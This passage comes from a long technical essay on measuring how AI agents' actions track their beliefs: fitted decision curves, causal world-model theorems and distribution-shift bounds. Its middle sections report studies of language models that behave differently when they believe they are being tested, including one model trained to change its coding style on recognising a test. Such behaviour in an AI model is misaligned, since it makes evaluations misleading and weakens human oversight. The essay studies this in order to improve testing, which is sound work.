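2. At each value, run it many times and record the share of runs in which it checks.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these shares.
4. Read off the threshold, where the curve crosses one half, and the slope there.

A common choice is a curve that is logistic in the log-odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)):

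logit(chance of checking) = a + b × logit(p).

The threshold z is the value of p at which the right side is zero, so logit(z) = −a/b. The number b controls how abruptly the agent switches. We can find the slope in four steps:

1. Let q be the chance of checking. When its log-odds rise by a small amount, q rises by q(1 − q) times that amount.
2. When p rises by a small amount, its log-odds rise by that amount divided by p(1 − p).
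3. The slope of q with respect to p is therefore b × q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)).
4. At the threshold, q is 1/2 and p is z, so the slope is b / (4z(1 − z)).

The slope is b for a threshold of 0.5 and 5.3 times b for a threshold of 0.05, because the same change in p changes the log-odds more when p is small. The table compares three agents that all have a threshold of 0.05.

| b | Slope at threshold | Rise in chance of checking, p = 0.049 to 0.051 | Chance of wrong action, p = 0.01 | Chance of wrong action, p = 0.10 |
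|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 1 point | 16% | 32% |
| 10 | 53 | 10 points | under 0.001% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 526 | 78 points | practically 0 | practically 0 |

As b grows, the agent's actions fit its beliefs and utilities more closely, and its slope at the threshold grows without limit. A more coherent agent is therefore more sensitive near the threshold and less sensitive far from it. A shallow slope may only mean that the agent often picks the worse action, as it does at a high softmax temperature.

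The curve is not always steepest at the threshold. With b = 1, it is the same as the curve for the best thoroughness of a check on the sliding scale, and its steepest slope is 19, at p = 0. With b below 1, the curve is infinitely steep at p = 0, so it has no Lipschitz constant. If we measure changes in p by log-odds instead, the Lipschitz constant is b/4 for every b, but a move from 0.0001 to 0.001 then counts as almost three times as large as one from 0.4 to 0.6.

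### What can go wrong with a fitted slope

Measuring a slope from two nearby probabilities takes many runs. For the agent with b = 10, the shares at 0.049 and 0.051 differ by 10 percentage points. With 100 runs at each value, the standard error of that difference is 7 percentage points. Fitting one curve to all the data reduces the error, but the estimated slope then depends on the shape assumed for the curve.

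Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show how much the shape of the response curve can matter. They asked 44 open models questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to score each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it would bring the situation to normal. For each model, they then fitted a curve relating the share of "yes" answers to this score, using the slope to measure sensitivity and the crossing point to measure readiness to act.

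These two properties can vary separately. The fitted curves for two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model crossed one half at +2.18 and −1.10, so the first was reluctant to act and the second too ready. However, a step at zero predicted the models' answers as well as the smooth curve did. The models mostly responded to whether an action helped and hardly at all to how much. In 9 of the 21 models whose crossing points Dong and colleagues considered well determined, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so the crossing point exists only on the fitted curve. Four models also seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred the word "no", which showed up when the question was reversed so that "no" meant acting.

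Some choices don't depend on the probability. Experiments on perception usually account for them by adding a lapse rate to the curve, as *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes. If an agent picks at random in 10% of runs, its chance of checking levels off at 5% and 95%. A curve fitted without a lapse rate will usually be too shallow. In the paper's simulated example, higher stakes make the fitted slope steeper and lapses rarer, while the threshold stays roughly the same. A slope measured with low stakes may therefore underestimate the slope at higher stakes.

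Errors in the measured belief also flatten the curve. Suppose an agent switches exactly at 0.05, but the probabilities it reports differ from its real ones by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. If its beliefs are spread evenly around the threshold, the fitted slope is about 40, although the true slope is infinite. An upper limit on sensitivity based on the fitted slope may therefore be too low.

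Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, fitted such a curve for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They had it answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain, which it chose 57% of the time. The fitted confidence threshold was about 77%. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, a slope of only about 1.2. The prompt advised caution, so a different prompt might well give a different threshold.

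A fitted curve shows that confidence and choice are correlated, but not whether confidence affects choice. To test that, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest, mostly because its confidence had changed rather than how it used that confidence.

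### One belief behind sixteen answers

A fitted decision function is most useful if the same belief explains an agent's choices across many questions. Smolin and Wilder tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- **Medicine:** whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, based on US survey data.
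- **A social game:** whether a given player in a game of Werewolf secretly belongs to the side that is eliminating the others.
- **Science:** which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, using a number, a five-point scale or a choice of ranges. In one, it made a plain decision. The other 12 combined four decision thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%, with three ways of presenting them. For example, a prompt could give a threshold of 5% directly, describe a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins 19 points or loses 1. An agent that maximises expected utility would make the same choice in all three.

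The statistical model gives each case a single number between 0 and 1, which represents the language model's degree of belief. Each decision follows the logistic curve above, with this belief in place of p. The statistical model assumes that the reported probabilities equal the belief on average, which fixes the belief's scale. Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some of the cases and tested them on others. They inferred the belief from the three probability reports to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the reports.

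For the most capable of the nine language models, the predictions correctly ranked pairs of cases with different answers 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. Allowing two numbers per case, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference. For the best models, predictions from the reported probability alone performed over 90% as well as predictions from all the other answers together.

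Stronger models also came closer to acting on a sharp threshold. In weaker models, the chance of acting rose only weakly and noisily with the inferred belief. By the formula above, the models whose behaviour is easiest to explain probably have the steepest slopes at their thresholds.

The threshold also depended on the model. Among three models compared, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, had fitted thresholds closest to the instructed ones. The weaker models' thresholds varied with how the choice was presented, and these models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. A threshold measured with one wording may therefore be wrong for another, though this matters less for the strongest models.

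The belief itself can vary between runs on the same case. In another experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An agent near a steep threshold may therefore act differently in two runs on the same input.

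### Stated probabilities and actual choices

In February 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated probabilities can be treated as its beliefs, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave language models information about patients in four diagnostic tasks. In one conversation they asked for the probability that a patient had the condition, and in another they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

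If the model's stated probability guides its choice, the data should meet two requirements. First, once we know the stated probability, also knowing the choice should not help us predict whether the patient has the condition. If it does, the model used information that its stated probability doesn't reflect. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the condition is present. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two requirements are essentially all that such data can test if we assume nothing about the agent's utilities. When both are met, the data match those of some agent that approximately maximises expected utility using the stated probabilities.

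The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the failures were fairly small for the strongest models. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Only one combination, Llama on infants with fever, clearly violated the second condition. In nine others, choices clearly shifted in the right direction.

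Even small failures of the first condition matter for a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the agent in the running example states a fault probability of 0.04 for two systems, but proceeds with one and checks the other, which is in fact more likely to be faulty. The distance between the two stated probabilities is zero, so no finite constant can bound the change in action. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests wouldn't prove that the reports are sincere, since a sophisticated agent could misreport deliberately.

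A tester who gives the agent the probability doesn't need the agent to report it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this with 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Each prompt contained the model's own answer to a factual question, the probability that the answer was correct, and an instruction to give the answer only if that probability was above a threshold. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

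The fitted values of b ranged from 0.02 to 0.98. At a threshold of 0.75, even the highest value gives a slope of only 1.3. When the instructed threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the fitted threshold rose by 0.07 to 0.31 in two of the four model families and fell in another. Some models' choices depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability. The stated probability was therefore not quite the belief they acted on, and the curve for it isn't exactly their decision function. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored 0.46 and 0.31, so these results are a poor guide to the strongest models.

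### The effect of one sentence

Wording had a much larger effect in Moon's main experiment, where the models had to judge their own chance of being right. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point. The rate started at 93%, which left little room for a rise, but it didn't rise with the threshold when the line was absent either. A tester who varied only the threshold would have concluded that these models were very stable.

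*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how adding one sentence to a model's reasoning affects its next move. The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. It reasoned in text before each move. The researchers stopped it at 240 points in its reasoning, measured how likely it was to choose each move, and added a sentence stating that its second choice was correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which that second choice differed from the move the model eventually made in the original run.

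| Probability of the original move before the sentence | Share of cases that switched |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the content of the added sentence. A strong preference gave some protection, as a large gap does in the margin certificates, but it was far from guaranteeing that the preferred move would stay the same. The added sentence named a move and appeared within the model's own reasoning, so adding it was a much bigger intervention than a small change in probabilities. The experiment also covers only one model and one grid.

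Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings as it reasoned without interference. The model changed its preferred move 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its answers about the current state becoming right or wrong. A curve that relates actions only to these reported beliefs would therefore not capture what caused most of the changes.

### Being tested as a context

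One sentence can also change what an agent believes about its own situation, including whether it is being tested. That belief is part of the context, just as the probability of a fault is. It can affect a choice for ordinary reasons. For example, a mistake in a simulation harms nobody, and the agent may infer from signs of a test which answer the tester wants.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) measured the effect of telling a model that it is being tested. The prompt asked the model to act as the leader of a country and rate its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. It described each of five facts as low or high, which gives 32 scenarios. Twenty models judged each scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

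The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, a fall of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). Every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed the most. Its average dropped by 26.77 points, and with the sentence added it gave almost every scenario a zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the least, with a drop of 5.41 points.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Because ratings varied less with the sentence than without it, Chupilkin divided each effect by the standard deviation of the model's ratings in the same condition. The table shows the average size of each effect in these units.

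| Fact changed from low to high | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12, mainly because the models gave less relative weight to success and domestic support. The slight rise in the relative weight of civilian victims could be due to chance.

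The model therefore responded much less to a probability when it had been told about a test. The drop was even larger in the original rating points, because the ratings were also closer together. A tester who measured sensitivity only with the sentence about the test would have underestimated the model's sensitivity without it. Because the facts were only "low" or "high", the experiment can't give a slope per unit of probability.

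The sentence mentions both a test and human values, so the design can't separate their effects. Some of the effect may come from models treating the sentence as an instruction to put human values first. The version without the sentence isn't ordinary use either, because a request to rate a war on a numerical scale may itself look like a test. The results show that judgments depend on the framing, but Chupilkin doesn't claim they show deception.

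### Why studies of test awareness disagree

Other studies find effects that vary a lot between models. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, strengthened or weakened the internal signs of test awareness in three open models. This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the task. The average effect across several models could therefore be close to zero even if each model responds strongly.

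There is also evidence of very small effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

These results are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Chupilkin told the models about the test, while the studies of spoken awareness compare what models do when they mention a test and when they don't. A model may register a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open models. They could tell benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations using the models' internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, their best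 measure for each model picked out the benchmark prompt more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a benchmark contained no sign that the model recognised a test, and the internal measure did little to predict which outputs would.

Benchmark prompts differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences. Still, if a model doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one, and a small effect of mentioning a test doesn't rule out a larger effect of recognising it.

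### Slopes in tests and slopes in use

Suppose the agent in the running example assigns probability t to being in a test, and its chance of checking follows

logit(chance of checking) = 2 × (logit(p) − logit(0.05)) + 3t.

| Probability of a fault | Checks in a recognised test (t = 1) | Checks in use (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 93% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 97% | 60% |

When a tester raises the fault probability p from 0.04 to 0.06, the agent's chance of checking rises by 4 percentage points. In use, the same change raises it by 21 points. The agent's formula is the same in both cases, but in the test the agent is already so likely to check that raising p makes little difference. Testing a wider range of probabilities would show that the chance of checking rises steeply near p = 0.012. But the tester would still expect the agent to check about 95% of the time at p = 0.05,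 when in use it checks only half the time.

To cover both settings, a bound needs a second term:

change in the chance of checking ≤ L_p × change in p + L_t × change in t.

Here L_p and L_t are the steepest slopes in p and t across all the situations the bound should cover. Tests in which t is always close to 1 provide no information about L_t, and they show the slope in p only for an agent that believes it is in a test.

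The tester can't set t directly, because the agent forms this belief from whatever it sees. Two prompts that differ by only one sentence, like Chupilkin's, may therefore be far apart for the agent. As with the two delete commands, a distance based on wording doesn't capture the difference that matters. If the distance includes t, a test and a real task can be far apart even when they pose the same problem.

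Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, show that a language model can behave differently in a test than in use. They trained a model to write code in a slightly different style when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they could then make it behave during a test as it would in use. This method could help evaluators, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers had created the difference in behaviour themselves.

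For testers without such access, Chupilkin recommends varying how obvious the test is and reporting both the model's average answer and how it responds to the facts of each case. This gives some idea of L_t, but only over the range of t that the prompts produce, which is very small if the model takes every prompt for a test. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

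## Checking that the agent changes its action when it should

An agent is most stable when it does the same thing whatever it believes. If the agent in the running example always proceeds, its decision function has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and a tester who varies the fault probability p gets a flat curve. But when a fault is certain, the agent's regret is 95, the most that the table of utilities allows. If a fault lost the agent a billion units of utility instead of 90, its regret could reach about a billion. An agent that always checks also has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the constant can't distinguish the two agents, even though the second agent's regret never exceeds 5.

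Low regret requires some sensitivity to changes in p. By the earlier limit on randomised choice, an agent that knows p and keeps its regret to at most 0.5 for every p must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 12.5.

A test of adaptation therefore has to include changes that should make the agent switch actions, and measure its regret before and after the switch. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows how much an agent must know to pass such a test for a very wide range of changes.

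### Shifts as interventions

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph with a node for each variable in the environment, one for the agent's decision and one for its utility. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. Each variable in the environment has a probability for each of its values, given its direct causes.

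For example, suppose wear causes faults. A worn machine has a fault with probability 0.04 and an unworn one with probability 0.01. Two thirds of the machines are worn, so the overall probability of a fault, p, is 0.03. The diagram has arrows from wear to fault, from fault to utility, and from decision to utility.

A distribution shift is then an intervention, meaning a change to part of this system. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which replace a variable's value according to a fixed rule that depends only on that value. Forcing a fault in every task and adding an hour to every repair are both local interventions. We can define them without knowing which variables affect which. We would need to know this to define a rule that makes wear depend on faults, because the rule would create a loop if faults already depended on wear.

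A mixture of interventions applies one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a coin that always lands heads. A single local intervention can't make it fair, because it turns every head into the same value. A mixture of "set to heads" and "set to tails" can give any frequency of heads. More generally, mixtures can produce any distribution over the listed contexts.

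The distances used so far measure only how far a distribution moves. An intervention also specifies which part of the environment changed, and this determines what happens to everything that depends on that part.

### The theorems

Besides assuming that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, Richens and Everitt assume that the best policy depends on the context distribution, which excludes problems where a constant agent would be perfect. They then prove three results:

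- If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that affect its utility, including those that matter only through what the agent observes. This holds for almost all environments.
- If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ.
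- Conversely, a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε is enough to find policies with regret roughly proportional to ε.

The last result holds for any utility function over the same variables, so an agent that adapts well enough while pursuing one goal has the information it needs to pursue other goals in that environment.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives a procedure for an outsider who knows the agent's utilities, chooses the interventions and sees only the agent's decisions. In the running example, it works as follows:

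1. Leave the machines alone. The agent proceeds, so the outsider knows only that p is at most 0.05.
2. Find an intervention that makes the other action best. Here, that means forcing a fault.
3. Mix the two by forcing a fault with probability q and otherwise leaving the machine alone. The total probability of a fault is now (1 − q)p + q.
4. Tell the agent about the mixture and vary q to find where it switches to checking. An optimal agent switches when (1 − q)p + q = 0.05.
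5. Solve for p, which gives p = (0.05 − q) / (1 − q).

If the agent switches at q = 0.0206, p must be 0.03. The agent switches only once because each action's expected utility is linear in q. If the agent had been checking at the start, the outsider would have prevented faults with probability q instead of forcing them.

Richens and Everitt estimate the switching point by trying random values of q between 0 and 1 and counting how often the agent takes each action. With 1,000 tries, the standard error here would be about 0.0045. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the switch would locate it to within 0.001 using only ten of the agent's choices.

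The outsider can then learn about wear, although wear doesn't appear in the table of utilities. If every machine is worn, the agent switches at q = 0.0104, which gives a fault probability of 0.04. If none is worn, it switches at q = 0.0404, which gives a fault probability of 0.01. The switching points differ, so wear must affect faults. The overall fault rate is 0.03, so if w is the share of worn machines, 0.04w + 0.01(1 − w) = 0.03 and w is two thirds. The general proof works backwards from utility in the same way, one variable at a time.

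Ordinary records of wear and faults wouldn't be enough to work this out. They might show that worn machines have more faults, but this could be because wear causes faults or because faults cause wear. If the owner replaces every worn part, faults become rarer in the first case and stay as common in the second. To choose well after the replacement, an agent needs to know which is true. Richens and Everitt similarly point out that a classifier with unlimited data on how features and labels occur together may still lack the causal information it needs to adapt to a shift in either.

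### When the agent has some regret

Near the switch, the regret from taking the wrong action is 100 times the distance between the total fault probability and 0.05. An agent with a tolerated regret of 0.5 may therefore switch at any total fault probability from 0.045 to 0.055. With p = 0.03, the switch can come at any q from 0.0155 to 0.0258. An outsider who assumes the agent switches at a total fault probability of exactly 0.05 will estimate p at between 0.025 and 0.035. Reducing the tolerated regret to 0.05 narrows this range to about 0.0295 to 0.0305.

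With a tolerated regret of 0.5, the outsider can still tell that wear affects faults, because the ranges around 0.04 and 0.01 don't overlap. If the true values were 0.032 and 0.028, the ranges would overlap, and Richens and Everitt's method would leave out the arrow from wear to faults. The method can miss weak causes but doesn't add false ones. With a tolerated regret of 5, even the agent that always checks stays within the limit, so the outsider can't learn anything from its choices.

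*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a commentary, argues that the approximate theorem needs three assumptions the original paper doesn't state. The agent must not randomise, its regret must be low after every observation and not just on average, and its switching points must be slightly shifted versions of the optimal ones.

The first two can fail in the running example. An agent that randomises may check a quarter of the time when proceeding is better by 2, and its regret is still 0.5. The outsider then has to repeat each choice many times to find the point where the two actions are equally likely. That point may be up to 0.01 from the true threshold, instead of 0.005. If an alarm sounds in 1% of tasks, an agent could lose 50 each time it sounds and still have an average regret of 0.5. The outsider might then learn nothing about the environment from the agent's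 choices after an alarm.

Other proofs suggest that the basic idea still holds without these assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can achieve many different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that randomise, though the resulting estimate of the environment is less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret across a distribution of tasks. Its proof turns predictions into bets between two outcomes and shows that an agent with low regret can't often take the losing side when the stakes are high. If the agent observes everything, its bets can be used to approximate how its actions change the environment.

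### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 environments with random probabilities, utilities and direction of causation. Each environment had two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other, and an agent with two possible actions. The simulated agent chose at random when both actions met the regret bound and otherwise took the better one.

The method found the correct direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, even when the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions before the shift. Guessing would be right half the time. This suggests that an agent's choices can reveal causal structure even if the agent isn't close to optimal, at least in a very small environment.

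However, the researchers calculated the agent's choices from the true probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test whether training produces agents like this. They also gave the method the correct utilities. Suppose an outsider thinks the agent's decision threshold is 0.05 when it is 0.04. With p = 0.03, the agent switches at q = 0.0103, and the outsider wrongly concludes that p is 0.04. This could cause serious errors for a language model whose threshold changes with the wording of the prompt.

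### How demanding the assumptions are

The theorems use a very large set of shifts, which includes every mixture of local interventions on every variable, even variables the agent can't observe. Suppose a tester tries only values of q up to 0.01. With p = 0.03, the total fault probability never exceeds 0.0397, so the best action is always to proceed. The agent that always proceeds passes with zero regret. The tester learns that a good agent's p is below about 0.04, but can't tell whether the agent would ever switch. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but less.

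The agent also knows which shift has occurred. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* compares this to a sense organ outside the world, since a real agent has to infer changes from what it observes. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that can adapt without being told the shift could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information, so any knowledge required for known shifts is also required for unknown ones.

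This defends the theorem well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the test as evidence of reliability, because an agent may respond perfectly to every shift it is told about and still do badly when it has to notice the shift itself.

"Almost all environments" means that if we drew the probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. An exception can occur if wear makes repair times more variable without changing their average. Proceeding then has the same expected utility with or without wear, so we can't detect the effect from the agent's choices. Such an exact balance is unlikely to arise by accident, although engineers might design a system to produce one. Near-exceptions are a bigger concern, because an agent with some regret may not respond to a very weak effect.

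### Whether the model is inside the agent

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* argues that the theorems are only about behaviour. They don't show that an agent that "has learned" a causal model contains one and consults it. An outsider can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, just as one can reconstruct a utility function from consistent bets, but neither has to exist as a separate part of the agent. In the running example, the agent might have learned by trial and error to check whenever q is above 0.0206. That rule contains the information that p is 0.03, even if the agent never calculates p.

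The objection is correct, and it is consistent with Richens and Everitt's formal claim that the agent's policy and the causal model contain the same information. That may be enough to predict what the agent will do, but it is not enough to find or edit a model inside a neural network.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) also raises the concern that assuming low regret under interventions is practically the same as assuming a causal model, so using one to establish the other risks circular reasoning. This would be a problem for someone who simply asserted that an agent was robust and concluded that it understood its environment. But the equivalence is still useful in reverse. If neither an agent's training data nor anything else it knows can show whether wear causes faults, we shouldn't believe a claim that it will adapt well to every change in wear.

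### Actions that affect the environment

Many agents change the environment they act in. A self-driving car affects the traffic around it, and a factory robot moves the objects it works on. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the link between adaptation and causal knowledge holds for such agents too.

An example in their workshop paper has two variables, A and B, with values 0 and 1. The agent's decision affects B, and B may affect A. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches A and 0 otherwise. The outsider sets B to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets A to 1. The agent switches between its two decisions at q = 5/7. At that point A must be equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability that A is 0 when B is set to 0 must be 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7. Repeating the procedure with B set to 1 gives 0.1,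 so B does affect A.

The algorithm in the workshop paper requires an optimal agent and an outsider who already knows the direct effects of the agent's decision, so it recovers only the rest of the environment. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For n variables with two values each, one term in the running time is 2^(2n), about a trillion when n is 20. In AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli says the algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose and no scalable version exists yet.

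### Planning for an unknown shift

An agent that isn't told what has changed can treat the change as another unknown. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) develops this idea for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent can't see the whole state. In the paper's example, a delivery rover moves from a city with a mild climate to a place where friction and visibility are different. The rover has a joint belief about the current state and which intervention has occurred, and updates it with each observation.

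Suppose the agent in the running example thinks there is a 10% chance that the fault rate has risen from 0.01 to 0.10. Its overall probability of a fault is 0.019, so it proceeds. If a fault occurs, Bayes' rule raises the 10% to 53% and the probability of a fault in the next task to 0.057, so the agent starts checking. If it then sees four tasks in a row without a fault, it goes back to proceeding.

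Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the best attainable value is still piecewise linear and convex in the joint belief. In the running example, its graph is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. Standard planning algorithms rely on this shape. Some other ways of representing uncertainty about the environment don't preserve it, but this one does because an unknown shift acts like another hidden part of the state. With bounded rewards, the value is also Lipschitz in the joint belief.

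Observing the new frequencies may not be enough to identify the shift. Suppose a fair coin now lands heads 75% of the time. An intervention may have turned half of the tails into heads, or it may have turned all the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Both interventions give 75%, but if the coin had always landed heads, the first would have left it unchanged and the second would have made it fair.

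The agent's list of possible shifts can also be incomplete. If the fault rate has risen to 0.045, an agent that considers only 0.01 and 0.10 will eventually become almost certain that the rate is 0.10. It will then keep checking, although proceeding would earn 0.5 more per task.

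## Comparing the assumed shift with the real one

Any guarantee under distribution shift has a shift radius, the largest distance between the assumed and actual distributions that it covers. For example, the method in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) protects a policy if the true test distribution lies within the chosen radius. Relying on such a guarantee therefore requires some idea of how large the real shift will be.

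### Where the radius comes from

Analysts often base the radius on sampling error. An analyst with n past tasks has only the empirical distribution, which gives each task a probability of 1/n. Standard results bound its likely distance from the distribution that produced the tasks, so the analyst can choose a radius that covers this distance with, say, 95% probability. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, describes this radius as safe but not necessarily tight. The result behind it also assumes that extreme values are very rare, which is hard to check with an ordinary sample.

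A radius chosen this way accounts only for the error that comes from having a finite sample. If the agent moves to a new site, its tasks come from a different distribution. More data from the old site won't show how different that distribution is, and no data is available from future contexts.

An analyst can instead base the radius on the sizes of past shifts. Guo does this with conformal prediction, which sets a margin wide enough for a chosen share of past errors. Suppose an operator has already moved the agent to 19 new sites and knows how far each site's distribution was from the assumed one. The largest of these distances will be at least as large as a twentieth site's distance with a probability of at least 95%, because the twentieth site is the furthest at most one time in 20. This requires the sites to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 was equally likely. If each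 new site tends to be further from the assumed distribution than the last, the true probability is lower. In Guo's experiments, calibration could make the guarantees more reliable, but it didn't always lead to smaller radii or better decisions.

### Estimating a distance in many dimensions

Even with data from the new site, it is hard to measure how far its distribution has moved. If each context is a list of d numbers and d is above 2, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, attribute this result to Dudley. Halving the error in 10 dimensions therefore takes about 1,000 (2^10) times as much data.

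*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) sketches the reason, and we can apply its argument to 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random from a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

1. Draw a ball of radius 0.42 around each point. In ten dimensions, each ball has a volume of about 0.00044, so together they fill less than half of the cube.
2. More than half of the probability is therefore more than 0.42 away from every point in the sample.
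3. Any transport plan has to move that probability at least 0.42, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21.

With a million points, the same argument works for balls of radius 0.21 and gives a distance of at least 0.105.

An operator who compares 1,000 inputs from testing with 1,000 from use would thus find an average distance of at least 0.21 even if nothing had changed. A sensible check is to split the test inputs in two and measure the distance between the halves. If the inputs from use are no further from the test inputs than the halves are from each other, the comparison provides no evidence of a shift, though the error could still mask a small one.

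Better statistical methods help only a little. Liang (2019), in *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric*, proves that estimating the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is hardly easier than estimating the distributions. Some methods converge faster if the probability densities are smooth. With one degree of smoothness in 10 dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of about 1,000 times.

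Weed and Bach show that how quickly the error falls as data is added depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which may be smaller than the length of the list. If three underlying quantities determine ten sensor readings, halving the error takes about eight times the data. But they also show that the error can fall quickly at first and much more slowly later, so early progress is a poor guide to how much data the operator will need.

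Another option is to use the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both distributions onto many lines and averages the distances between the projections. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies its convergence rates, which don't worsen with dimension. However, the sliced distance is never larger than the ordinary Wasserstein distance and can be much smaller, so we can't multiply it by a Lipschitz constant to bound the change in expected utility.

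If the operator can see outcomes, estimating average utility directly is usually easier. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) contrasts the Wasserstein rate with that of ordinary averages, whose error shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, so halving it takes only four times the data. Similarly, an operator who knows that only the share of faults matters can ignore the other details of each task. If 3% of 10,000 tasks have a fault, the standard error of that share is about 0.0017. This works only if the operator has a complete list of contexts.

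### A context missing from the list

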